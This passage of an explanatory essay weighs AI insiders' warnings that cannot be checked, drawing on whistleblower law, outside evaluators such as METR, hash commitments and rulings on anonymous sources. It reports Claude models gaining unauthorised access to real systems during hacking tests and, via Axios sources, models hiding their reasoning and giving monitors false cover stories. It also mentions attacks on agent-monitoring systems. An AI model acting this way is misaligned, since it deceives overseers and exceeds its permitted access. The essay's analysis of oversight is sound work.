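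A March 2024 review by the Pentagon's office for such sightings found no evidence that any government programme or company had ever held extraterrestrial technology. It attributed the claims largely to misunderstandings about real secret programmes and to circular reporting, in which a small group of people repeated the story to one another and to investigators. If that is right, Grusch's 40 witnesses were closer to a single source than to 40. His supporters replied that the Pentagon was investigating itself, which is a reasonable objection to the reviewer but not evidence of a craft.

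In February 2026 President Trump told government agencies to find and release their files on unidentified objects and extraterrestrial life, and releases followed during the year. Nobody has yet shown the public a recovered craft. One convincing document could prove Grusch right, but no release can prove him wrong to people who think officials chose what to include. His claim therefore remains formally open, but it is much less probable because the review found something to explain where the story came from.

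These cases don't show how often warnings based on secret evidence turn out to be true. One was false, one was true and one remains unproven, but a different choice of three could have produced any other mix. Famous cases also differ from ordinary ones. The false claim about Iraq is famous because a war followed, while a correct warning that leads officials to prevent an attack quietly may never become public. A usable base rate would require a list of every warning in a defined class, compiled before anyone knew the outcomes. For warnings about AI, that list would be short, and most of the warnings on it would still be unresolved.

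## Can the evidence be checked without being published?

AI insiders can show their evidence to someone without publishing it. American officials could not have published their whole file on Iraq without exposing people who had helped them, but an independent reader of that file could have asked how many sources supported the claim about mobile laboratories, and told the public that there was really only one. How much a private reading helps the public depends on who the reader is, what they can check and what they may say afterwards.

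### An inspector who reads the file

US intelligence agencies have had a formal procedure for this since 1998. An employee who wants to tell Congress about an "urgent concern" takes the complaint to an inspector general, an official who investigates the agencies from within. The law defines an urgent concern as a serious problem, abuse or breach of law involving classified information, and it excludes differences of opinion about public policy. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint "appears credible". If it does, the inspector general sends it to the director of national intelligence, who has seven days to pass it to Congress's intelligence committees.

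The inspector and the committees see the evidence. The public usually learns nothing, or only that the inspector found the complaint credible, so it has to trust the inspector's competence and independence.

In 2019, an inspector general's brief verdict on a complaint helped bring the evidence to light. An intelligence officer had complained that President Trump pressed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, in a telephone call to investigate a political rival. The officer had not been on the call and relied on colleagues' accounts. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, noted "some indicia of an arguable political bias" in the complainant but still judged the complaint urgent and credible. Justice Department lawyers argued that the law did not require sending it to Congress, and the acting director of national intelligence held it back. Atkinson then told the congressional intelligence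 committees that a complaint existed, without describing its contents. Under pressure from Congress, the White House released its record of the call on 25 September, which showed Trump asking Zelensky to look into Joe Biden. Atkinson's verdict had given Congress a reason to demand evidence that the public could judge for itself. Trump dismissed him the following April.

"Appears credible" is a low standard, which is why the same finding did little to establish Grusch's claims about recovered craft. In the running example, a sincere insider's warning raises the estimate of the danger from 10% to 25%. Suppose an inspector who then reads the insider's file would call it credible with probability 0.9 if the danger is real and 0.3 if it is not, since an honest mistake can look convincing on paper. A finding of "credible" would have a likelihood ratio of 3 and raise the estimate to 50%. If the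 inspector could also rerun the test, and would confirm the result with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.05 if it is not, a confirmation would have a ratio of 16 and raise the estimate from 25% to 84%. Rerunning the test therefore provides much stronger evidence than reading the documents.

The political theorist Rahul Sagar doubts that such overseers can reassure the public. In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), he argues that legislators who see state secrets must keep them, so voters can't tell whether they are scrutinising officials or going along with them. Overseers may also share the interests of the people they oversee. He had an example from Iraq of a lesser failing, inattention. Senators could read the full 92-page assessment of Iraqi weapons, including the dissents, before they voted on the war. The *Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six had read past the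 five-page summary.

Sagar is also unhappy with leaks. A leaker chooses which part of the secret to reveal, and the public can't see whether the rest would justify what officials did. To correct a misleading leak, officials may have to reveal more secrets. Sagar therefore wants people who go public to give their names, so that others can examine their motives. Coxon did well by that standard, but knowing his name doesn't help anyone find out what he left out.

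The risk that an overseer shares the company's interests weakens reassuring verdicts more than alarming ones. Suppose that half of inspectors clear the company whatever they find, while the rest behave as above. A finding of "credible" still has a ratio of 3, because only an honest inspector would make it. A finding of "not credible" would lower the estimate from 25% to about 5% if the inspector were known to be honest, but in this case it lowers the estimate only to 18%.

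### Official channels for AI staff

No inspector general has a legal right to enter an AI company and read its test logs in response to a worker's complaint. The closest equivalents in late 2026 are two laws in force and one American bill.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of the largest AI developers who report that a catastrophic risk poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. They may report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might not have covered Coxon, who worked on pretraining. The attorney general can demand documents and sue a company that breaks the law, but SB 53 does not give the office a laboratory or a right to test unreleased models. The law exempts employees'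 reports from public records requests, though from 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymous, aggregated summary of them each year. Readers might learn from it how many reports employees sent, but not which were accurate.

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. Insiders can use it anonymously and answer follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the Act, including some who go public after an authority has failed to act. The AI Office is the only official recipient here that can really test a claim. It can demand documents, order access to a model, appoint outside experts to evaluate it, and fine the developer. These powers cover models on the European market, but it is less clear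 how far they extend to models that a company uses only internally. The Act also requires the Office to protect trade secrets, so it may confirm a claim without being able to explain how.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with colleagues from both parties in May 2025, would protect staff across the United States who report dangers to the public or breaches of law to regulators, the attorney general, Congress or managers. Companies could not make employees sign the protection away. The bill had not become law by the end of 2025, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 without passing it.

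| Channel | Can the recipient test the claim? | Can the recipient tell the public? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Partly, by demanding documents | Yes, by suing; otherwise only in aggregated form |
| AI Office (EU) | Yes, by demanding documents and access to models on the market | Yes, within limits that protect trade secrets |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | It adds no powers to test | Congress could hold a hearing |

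Protecting insiders from dismissal makes it safer to report, but somebody still has to investigate. David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, warned the company in 2018 that the hull of its submersible Titan might be unsafe. OceanGate dismissed him and then sued him over confidential information. He complained to the federal agency for workplace safety, but settled with the company and withdrew his complaint before the agency had resolved it. Titan imploded in 2023, killing all five people aboard. An engineer with access to the hull could have tested his claim in 2018 without publishing any of OceanGate's designs.

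Lochridge's case is one of 30 whistleblower cases that Beri and Baker (2026) examined in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* to work out how governments should design a reporting office for AI. They drew the cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American charity that supports whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, but none is about AI. For each case, they filled in 58 fields from interviews and news reports. They left a field blank when the evidence was thin, so they give many results as ranges.

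Of the 30 whistleblowers, at least 87% seemed to have a moral motive and at least 33% seemed to have a grudge, so at least six seemed to have both. Anyone who dismissed insiders for having a grudge would have dismissed some of the best-known whistleblowers of the past half-century. Half of the 30 first reported to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83% eventually did. Employers or others retaliated against 57–67% of the 30, and four received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%.

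The sample can't show how often whistleblowers are right. Beri and Baker acknowledge that it contains only people who reported successfully, and that the lists favour famous cases. Someone whose complaint an investigator found baseless would be unlikely to appear on either list. For the running example, the study might help to estimate how many insiders with a true warning speak up, but not the 0.2 chance of a sincere false alarm. Beri and Baker also suspect that the preference for famous cases explains why only four of the 30 sought anonymity, because a named hero makes a better story.

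They advise governments to pay whistleblowers a share of the resulting fine, forbid retaliation, accept anonymous reports, offer guidance to people who are unsure whether they have a case, and hire enough staff. A reward makes a report weaker evidence of sincerity, just as paying people to resign would make resignations weaker evidence. This hardly matters to an office that can test the reports it receives. An office that can't test them would have to judge the sender's sincerity, as the public does.

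Checking evidence takes staff. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that 30 to 50 staff review the tips, or about 500 to 830 each per year. An AI office would receive far fewer reports, but checking just one might take weeks of an engineer's time and a lot of computing power.

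### Outside evaluators

Some AI companies now give outsiders access to private information before anyone complains. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, the nonprofit that Benton joined after leaving the company. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users and some was commercially sensitive. METR would see the private material and publish its conclusions.

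Anthropic chose METR as its evaluator, and no law obliges it to accept any particular one. A month earlier, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. A company that picks its own evaluator can avoid one it expects to be hostile. It may also turn one down for an innocent reason, such as a launch date, and outsiders usually can't tell the difference.

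Anthropic does not pay METR, which is funded by donations, mainly from foundations and wealthy individuals, and turns down gifts from employees of leading AI companies. METR does use large amounts of free computing credit from the companies it assesses, and it has promised to disclose any conflict of interest that it can't remove. This arrangement removes most of the reason an auditor paid by its client has to be agreeable. But METR still needs access, and an evaluator who embarrasses a company may not be invited back.

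So far METR has been willing to disagree in public. In May 2026 it published its view that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low (METR, 2026). A METR employee had spent three weeks that spring attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses.

METR's outlook inclines it in the opposite direction from the company. Its founders created it because they thought humanity could lose control of AI, so a sceptic may discount its alarming findings as Hamiel discounts Hubinger's. Its reassuring findings are harder to dismiss. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought the company had plausibly crossed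 its own early warning threshold by then.

#### What evaluators may publish

How far readers can trust a published review depends partly on its terms, which vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic redact or veto the text. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. Still, the power to veto weakens even a review that the company leaves alone. If companies blocked every critical review, the public would see only favourable ones and would not know how many had been blocked. METR (2026) tested the model Claude Mythos 5.2 under an agreement that let Anthropic review and edit METR's summary before both sides settled on the final text.

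METR negotiated better terms for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been removed and say whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published its main conclusions anyway, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. By contrast, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where it said so. Such statements let readers know how much they are taking on trust.

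Most of the METR staff on the Anthropic assessment judged that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. They wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that people at both organisations remained very uncertain. An outside expert reading the same material might have reached a different conclusion, but nobody outside the two organisations can find out.

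Access to the private file did let METR catch a difference in tone. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the speedup had plausibly exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement was true, but only someone who had read both versions could have known how close it was to being false.

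On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), who heads the company's operations in the UK and Ireland, refused a week later, saying the material could speed up rival developers. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that concerns about publication did not justify withholding the report from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December. His argument is the stronger one if the committee can keep the report confidential. But if Anthropic agrees, the public will be relying on Byrne's committee as well as METR, and Sagar's question about who watches the overseers will apply to both.

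Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. She thinks the study of how AI might escape human control is too young for auditors to certify anything, because nobody has settled how to measure the risk. If evaluators published their evidence, other scientists would only have to trust them not to lie, and could form their own view of the hard judgements. Publication would also show which evaluators are good and make it harder for companies to hire friendly ones. She admits that redactions and limited staff time make full openness impossible. METR did not publish the prompts or code behind its report on the Hugging Face attack, but she thinks a careful reader's interpretation of it would be about as good as hers.

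#### Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents

Outside review had a direct test in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests that one partner company had built. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had connected them to the real internet.

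Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and announced them on 30 July. It found the fourth in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. That incident, from January, was in a batch of tests that also had internet access but that the search had missed. The prospect of outside review had improved the company's own checking before METR published anything.

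Anthropic then widened the search to some 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The size of the search matters because of Sagar's worry about partial leaks. If an employee had leaked one of the four transcripts, readers could not have told whether there were four or four thousand. But to believe the total, readers must trust a search that Anthropic ran with its own model, after an earlier search had missed something.

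METR is the obvious body to check that search, and Anthropic agreed to let it review the incidents. No result was on METR's website in early December. Its *Updates* page, which leaves out some of its reports, listed nothing on the incidents in late November. On 5 December its home page featured its investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident but no equivalent for Anthropic. The review may be taking time. Until it appears, the public has Anthropic's own account and knows that METR is looking at the transcripts.

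Sharing secrets with an evaluator also gives attackers another place to steal them from. METR reported in August that attackers had taken one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Companies that refuse evaluators access on security grounds can now cite this incident, though it was minor.

### Sealing a document with a hash

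An insider can also commit to a document without showing it to anyone. In 1676 the English scientist Robert Hooke secured his claim to a discovery without revealing it by publishing a string of jumbled letters. Two years later he rearranged them into the Latin sentence that states his law of springs. Anagrams are unreliable for this, however, because the same letters can spell different sentences. When Galileo hid a discovery about Saturn in an anagram, Johannes Kepler unscrambled it into a message about the moons of Mars.

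Modern cryptography does the job properly with a hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short code. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 64 characters, with about 10⁷⁷ possible codes. Changing a comma in the text changes the whole code. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the text, or to find two texts with the same code. An insider would use it like this:

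1. Write the document and add a long random string to the end.
2. Run the hash function on the whole text and publish the code somewhere with a reliable date.
3. Keep the document and the random string safe.
4. When it becomes possible to publish the document, release both, so that anyone can run the same function and compare the codes.

The random string prevents people from guessing the sealed text. Without it, if the text were a sentence naming one of a company's 4,000 employees, anyone could hash all 4,000 versions and see which one matched.

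Until the document is released, only the insider sees the evidence, and the public learns only that some text exists. After the release, the public can confirm, without trusting the insider, that this exact text existed on the date of the hash. But an insider can hash any text, including a forged test log, so a sealed warning deserves no more belief on the day of sealing than an unsealed one.

The date is still useful because, like an escrow's filing date, it rules out copying from later news, and nobody has to trust an escrow's records. But hashes allow a trick that an escrow could spot. Someone could seal ten predictions of disaster, one for each year from 2027 to 2036, and reveal only the one that came true. Readers need to know how many hashes the person published, and a person with several accounts can hide that.

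Anthropic used such commitments in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Many of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, and describing them would have helped attackers. The company instead published hashes of the details for some of them and promised to reveal the specifics after a fix. This use is close to ideal because, once a flaw is public, the software's maintainers can confirm that it was real, and the hash shows that Anthropic already knew about it in April. The hash can't show that the model found the flaw without a person's help. Hashes also couldn't support a claim about the total number of flaws unless the company published one for every flaw and later revealed the details of each.

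An employee who publishes a hash of a company document reveals that they kept a copy, which may already break their contract. Publishing a hash of their own account of what they saw is probably safer, but proves less. A company doesn't face this problem. Anthropic or METR could publish a hash of the unredacted October report, and if Byrne's committee or a court ever received the report, they could confirm that nobody had altered it since. SB 53 already requires developers who redact certain safety documents to keep the full versions for five years, and a hash published when the document was redacted would prove that the version on file was the original.

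Cryptography can prove a few claims as well as date them. A zero-knowledge proof shows a reader that a statement is true without revealing why. In March 2026 Google researchers published one to support their claim that they had designed a more efficient quantum attack on the cryptography behind Bitcoin, while keeping the design secret. The method works only for statements that a computer can check exactly, such as "this input makes this program fail". No one has put "this model deceived its monitors" in that form, because people still have to decide what counts as deceiving.

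### Claims that stay uncheckable

The intelligence law leaves out differences of opinion about policy because an inspector can establish whether an official broke a rule but has no special means of establishing whether a policy is unwise. An inspector would have the same difficulty with much of what AI insiders say. An evaluator with full access could examine every test that Hubinger has seen and still be unable to confirm his estimate of "over 10%" for the next decade. METR's staff and Anthropic's could not confidently agree on what the company's internal evidence showed even about the present.

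An evaluator with full access can still separate an insider's forecast from the observations behind it. They might report that the forecast rests mostly on two unpublished tests, that both tests were sound, and that the rest is a general view of technology that outsiders can accept or reject. Publishing a hash of the forecast could fix its date and wording, so that the insider couldn't quietly change the deadline later.

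A colleague's private fear is even harder to check, because the colleague is the best witness and has reasons to deny it. An inspector could interview the executives Coxon described, but those who were afraid could deny it. Messages might show that an executive had expressed fear, but people also say such things to please a worried colleague. If Coxon had written up each conversation on the day it happened and published a hash of his notes, he could now prove that he hadn't made them up after leaving, though the executives could still say he had misunderstood them.

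## How should an audience weigh a warning it cannot verify?

Most people have to judge a warning long before any inspector or evaluator has looked at the evidence. Intelligence officers, judges and journalists have long dealt with sources they can't check, and they have written rules for doing so. The rules weren't designed for AI insiders, but several of them carry over, along with some of their faults.

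### Grading the source and the content separately

Intelligence officers in NATO countries grade a report with a letter and a number, using a system the British Admiralty developed during the Second World War. The letter describes the source's record, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable). The number describes how likely the content is to be true given everything else the officer knows, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). An F or a 6 means the officer has no basis for judging. Officers should choose the letter and the number independently, because a reliable source can pass on a false rumour and a habitual liar can tell the truth.

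Under this system, most of the public would have to give Coxon an F, which means only that they don't know his record. His remark that models know when someone is testing them might get a 2 (probably true), since AI companies had published similar findings. His forecast for the end of the decade would get a 6. Kokotajlo might get a B for forecasts about technology and a lower grade for forecasts about society. Grading this way keeps an audience from treating an unknown speaker as untrustworthy, or from trusting everything a speaker says because one statement was credible.

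In practice, officers find it hard to grade a source's reliability and a report's accuracy separately. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes an American field exercise in which 87% of the graded reports had matching grades, such as A1 or C3, and 74% were B2. Samet then tested 37 US Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course. Only ten of them treated the letter and the number as independent.

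The captains also disagreed about what the words meant. Their estimates of the chance that a report from a "fairly reliable" source was true ranged from 40% to 80%. They agreed much more about which of two grades was stronger, so the system seems to work for ranking reports but badly for deciding how much to believe one. Samet suggested replacing the two grades with a single probability that already allows for the source's record, much as the calculations in the running example do.

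Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) gave similar tasks to 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public, and the two groups judged in much the same way. Both gave the source's record extra weight when judging how trustworthy the information was, but did not consistently do so when judging its accuracy. The participants saw only the grades and no actual report, so the experiment may understate the value of analysts' experience. But it gives no reason to think that ordinary readers of a warning are at a great disadvantage.

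### Anonymous tips

On 3 May 1978 the police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter accusing a married couple, Lance and Susan Gates, of dealing drugs. The writer predicted that Susan would drive to Florida that day, and that Lance would fly down a few days later and drive the car back with drugs in the trunk. An officer found that Lance had booked a flight for 5 May. Federal agents watched him arrive, spend the night in a motel room registered in his wife's name and drive north the next morning with a woman. A judge issued a search warrant, and the police found marijuana in the car and the house.

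Before the Supreme Court's *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the police had to show both how an informant knew and why anyone should believe the informant. An anonymous letter could hardly do either. The majority replaced this test with a practical judgement about whether all the circumstances together gave a "fair probability" of finding evidence. The informant's honesty and means of knowing still mattered, but strength in one could make up for weakness in the other. The police could also make up for a weakness by checking details themselves, since someone who correctly predicts a couple's unusual travel plans probably knows other things about them too.

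Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out in dissent that the letter's writer was wrong to expect Susan Gates to fly home. Rayner (1983), in *Illinois v Gates*, objected that judges would now find probable cause in evidence they used to think inadequate. Both criticisms are about how much a judge may overlook once the strict test is gone, and a flexible test does make it easier to ignore an awkward detail.

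In a later case, the US Supreme Court held that an accurate description of a suspect did not make an anonymous tip reliable enough to justify a search. In 1995 a caller told the Miami-Dade police that a young black man in a plaid shirt at a particular bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers went there, searched a 15-year-old in a plaid shirt and found a gun. Ginsburg (2000), in *Florida v. J.L.*, wrote for a unanimous Court that the search was unlawful because the caller had not explained how he or she knew about the gun and had predicted nothing that the police could test. Anyone passing the bus stop could have described the shirt. The tip turned out to be true, but Ginsburg judged the search by what the officers knew before they made it.

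AI insiders who mention events that the companies have already announced, such as the Hugging Face attack, are like the tipster who described the plaid shirt. Getting those events right doesn't show that they know anything hidden. An insider who said in October that a company would delay a particular model in November because it had failed a particular test would be more like the writer of the Gates letter. Even then, the insider might be a marketing employee who knew the launch date but had only heard a rumour about the test.

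### Unnamed witnesses and unnamed sources

American investors who sue a company for fraud often rely on former employees they do not name. A 1995 law requires their complaint to support a "strong inference" that executives meant to deceive, and since 2007 that inference has had to be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. In *Higginbotham v. Baxter International Inc.*, Easterbrook (2007) considered a suit over accounting fraud at a company's Brazilian subsidiary. The shareholders relied partly on five confidential witnesses, and their lawyers said they would never reveal the names. "Perhaps they are lying," the judge wrote. "Perhaps they don't even exist." He decided that courts should discount such witnesses, usually steeply, but not ignore them.

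Less than six months later, the same court accepted more than two dozen unnamed witnesses against the equipment maker Tellabs. Posner (2008), in *Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs Incorporated*, explained that the complaint described jobs that put the witnesses in a position to know the facts at first hand. They also gave convincing detail, and some confirmed one another's accounts. Posner would have preferred names but didn't think the complaint failed without them. A lawyer or reporter can therefore make an anonymous source much more useful by describing the source's job, although a precise description may identify someone on a small team.

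According to Securities Regulation Daily (2018), another appeals court considers how much detail the sources give, how they know it, how reliable they are, whether other facts support them, and whether the story is coherent and plausible. In a 2013 suit against Boeing, Easterbrook's court again called for a "heavy discount". The shareholders' supposed insider had denied almost everything their investigator attributed to him, and Mondaq's *The Fact Pattern Behind The Boeing Class Action Grounding* reports that the court upheld the dismissal of the case.

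The New York City Bar Association (2023) notes that courts have repeatedly recognised that naming informants can deter those with good information and expose them to retaliation. Easterbrook argued that secrecy only postpones these problems, because defendants are entitled to learn the names later in the suit. His argument is a good one for lawsuits, but a warning in the press has no later stage at which anyone questions the witness. That makes the steep discount on anonymous warnings more reasonable for AI insiders, but it also makes anonymity more valuable to them.

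Newsrooms have similar rules. The Associated Press (AP), one of the largest news agencies, allows its reporters to use an unnamed source only for information, not for opinion or speculation. The information must be vital to the story and unavailable in any other way, and the source must be reliable and positioned to have direct knowledge. An editor must know who the source is, the story must explain why the source wants anonymity, and AP normally seeks a second source. Under these rules, a reporter could use an unnamed researcher's description of a test, but not their prediction that AI will end humanity.

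Rules that require a second source fail when journalists are in a hurry and the source seems too senior to be wrong. In November 2022 the AP reported, on the word of one American intelligence official, that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland and killed two people. The missile had most likely come from Ukraine's air defences. The AP withdrew the story the next day and fired a reporter. Its rule could have prevented the mistake, but its staff relied on the official's position instead of waiting for a second source.

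### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how someone with no expertise could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence that might help. All five exist to some extent for AI insiders and their critics.

| Goldman's evidence | What an outsider can find about an AI insider | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
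| The experts' arguments | Posts, essays and interviews from both sides | The insider may have to leave out the decisive test |
| Agreement by other experts | Endorsements, open letters and surveys | Many of them share sources and training |
| Other experts' assessments, including credentials | Jobs, promotions and prizes | They certify skill at building AI, not at predicting its effects |
| Interests and biases | Shareholdings, job moves and old statements | Both sides usually have some |
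| Past record | Dated forecasts | Few insiders have one, and it is mostly about speed |

Novices often can't judge an expert's premises, but Goldman thinks they can still learn from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, that is some evidence that the first knows more. He warns, though, that a polished speaker can look better informed than a hesitant one who knows more. Hamiel, the sceptic, did better by this test, because neither Coxon's thread nor Hubinger's post answered his question about how exactly AI would kill everyone. But seven posts on X are not a debate, and other researchers have answered the question at length elsewhere.

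He is more confident about interests. If two experts contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, a novice with nothing else to go on should trust the other. He cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This should worry readers of a company's own safety reports at least as much as readers of a resignation letter. A bias that a whole profession shares is harder to detect, and AI safety may have acquired one by recruiting researchers from people who already feared AI.

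Goldman thinks past records may be the best evidence, because time can turn a question only experts can answer into one that anybody can. Few people today can say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day everyone there will know who was right. People cannot check a forecast of human extinction this way, but insiders can build a record with smaller predictions about what the next model will do or which safety measure will fail.

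The 2024 article *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic than Goldman about whether novices can reach a well-founded judgement by assessing the experts. That pessimism seems justified when an audience wants to settle who is right about extinction, but it needs much less to decide whether a claim deserves a proper investigation.

### Six questions, in order

These methods overlap a good deal, and an ordinary reader can combine them into six questions. The order matters because an early answer can make later questions unnecessary.

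1. **What exactly is claimed?** Separate observations from reports of belief and forecasts, and judge each alone. Drop anything the public already knew.
2. **Could this person have seen it?** Look for a job, a date or a project that would have given them access.
3. **What would they gain or lose by saying it?** Count money, attention, rivalries and the penalties for speaking, and compare them with what the person would gain or lose by keeping quiet.
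4. **Who else saw it separately?** Ask how each supporter came to know, before counting supporters.
5. **What would show it false?** Look for a test result, a date or a document that would make the speaker admit the mistake.
6. **Who could check?** Find someone with access who could report a verdict, and notice whether the speaker and the company want that check to happen.

Davila Montenegro (2026), a physicist advising science editors in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, also begins with the claim, asking whether insiders are reporting an experiment, extending a trend or giving a personal probability. He points out that a date adds a further claim. Someone who says AI will kill everyone by 2030 is predicting that dangerous systems will exist by then, that companies will deploy them, that safeguards will fail and that nobody will survive, and each step needs its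 own argument. Multiplying guessed probabilities for the four steps can mislead, though, because whatever makes one step likely may make the others likely too.

The next question is whether the speaker has access to the evidence, because without it even an honest speaker can add nothing. Goldman imagines sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while a man nearby describes the passing traffic. You can reasonably believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold.

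In the running example, the speaker's access to evidence determines how far apart the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 should be. What the speaker stands to gain or lose determines the chance that they are sincere, and the presence of other witnesses determines how many likelihood ratios the audience may multiply. If nothing could show a claim to be false, a bluffer can make it as safely as an honest witness, so its likelihood ratio should be close to 1.

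### The Axios report

According to a November report, many employees think their companies' strongest unreleased models are unsafe to release. The report is a good test case because its sources are anonymous and much of what they describe is secret.

Mills's main observation is that models hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false cover story. The statement that many employees no longer trust the models is a report of belief. The fear that executives will choose profit over safety is a forecast. So is one quoted researcher's warning that models will be able to trick people "successfully" if companies keep making them smarter, which concerns later models than the ones tested. Mills also mentions that an unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture. Anyone with enough computing power can check that proof, but it shows only that the model is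 capable, and nobody disputed that the companies had powerful models.

Mills describes some of the sources as having "direct knowledge of the implications of releasing these models", but nobody has direct knowledge of the implications of something that hasn't happened. The sources may well have read the logs, though she doesn't say so. Posner's witnesses were easier to assess because the complaint gave their jobs.

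The sources could have lost their jobs for talking to a reporter about secret tests, and because they were anonymous, they gained no fame. But they had taken sides in an argument inside their companies about whether to release new models or train them at all, and a story in Axios could help their side win. Those at Anthropic probably also held shares in the company, which had recently gone public. The story could have moved the share price in either direction, so it is hard to say what a selfish shareholder would have wanted.

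The sources came from two companies, so there may have been at least two separate sets of tests. If the claim about cover stories is false, an evaluator could show that by comparing what the models wrote with what they did. METR is the obvious candidate at Anthropic, where it has employee-like access, and OpenAI could invite an evaluator too. A claim that the gap between capability and control is "widening" would be much harder to refute, because nobody has agreed on how to measure it.

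These answers support only a range of likelihood ratios. At the low end, all the sources rely on one write-up and have an even chance of being sincere, so the ratio is 1.6 on the earlier assumptions. At the high end, sincere people at each company made separate observations, so the ratio is 3 × 3, or 9.

| Estimate of a serious hidden danger before the report | Low end (ratio 1.6) | High end (ratio 9) |
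|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 10% | 15% | 50% |
| 50% | 62% | 90% |

An audience that began at 10% should therefore end between 15% and 50%, or lower if it learns that most of the people who saw the tests were free to talk and were not alarmed. The starting estimates are invented, so the table shows how much the result depends on the unanswered questions but does not measure the real danger.

The narrower claim, that some models gave false cover stories in tests, is more credible. OpenAI had already admitted in September that it shelved a model partly because of deception, so even a cautious reader might have given this claim a 50% probability before Mills published, and should now give it between 62% and 90%. A reader can accept the claim and still doubt that the models threaten anyone outside the laboratory.

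### What a weak warning can justify

A range as wide as 15% to 50% may look useless, but people rarely need to know exactly how likely a danger is. They need to know whether it is likely enough for a particular response. If a response costs a certain amount and averts a certain loss when the danger is real, it is worthwhile when

probability of the danger > cost of the response ÷ loss it averts

Suppose that, measured in a common unit, an inquiry causes a loss of 1 and a pause in AI development causes a loss of 20. If the danger is real, the inquiry averts an expected loss of 25 and the pause averts 40.

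| Response | Cost | Loss averted if the danger is real | Worthwhile above | Net benefit at 15% | Net benefit at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 1 | 25 | 4% | 2.75 | 11.5 |
| Pause | 20 | 40 | 50% | −14 | 0 |

If the probability of danger is anywhere from 15% to 50%, the inquiry is worthwhile and the pause at best breaks even. So someone who puts the probability at 15% and someone who puts it at 50% can both support an inquiry. A sceptic who says the report doesn't justify a pause hasn't given a reason to ignore the report.

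On these numbers, the inquiry is a better first step than the pause even if the danger is certain, because it gains 24 and the pause gains 20. But if the danger is so close that an inquiry would avert only 10, an immediate pause is better once the probability of danger exceeds about 63%. People who want a pause now therefore need to argue both that the danger is probable and that there is no time to check.

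An inquiry also changes the estimate. If a sincere insider has raised it to 25% and an evaluator then reruns the test with the reliability assumed earlier, confirmation would raise the estimate to 84%, and failure to confirm would lower it to about 7%. Either result would make it clear whether a pause is justified.

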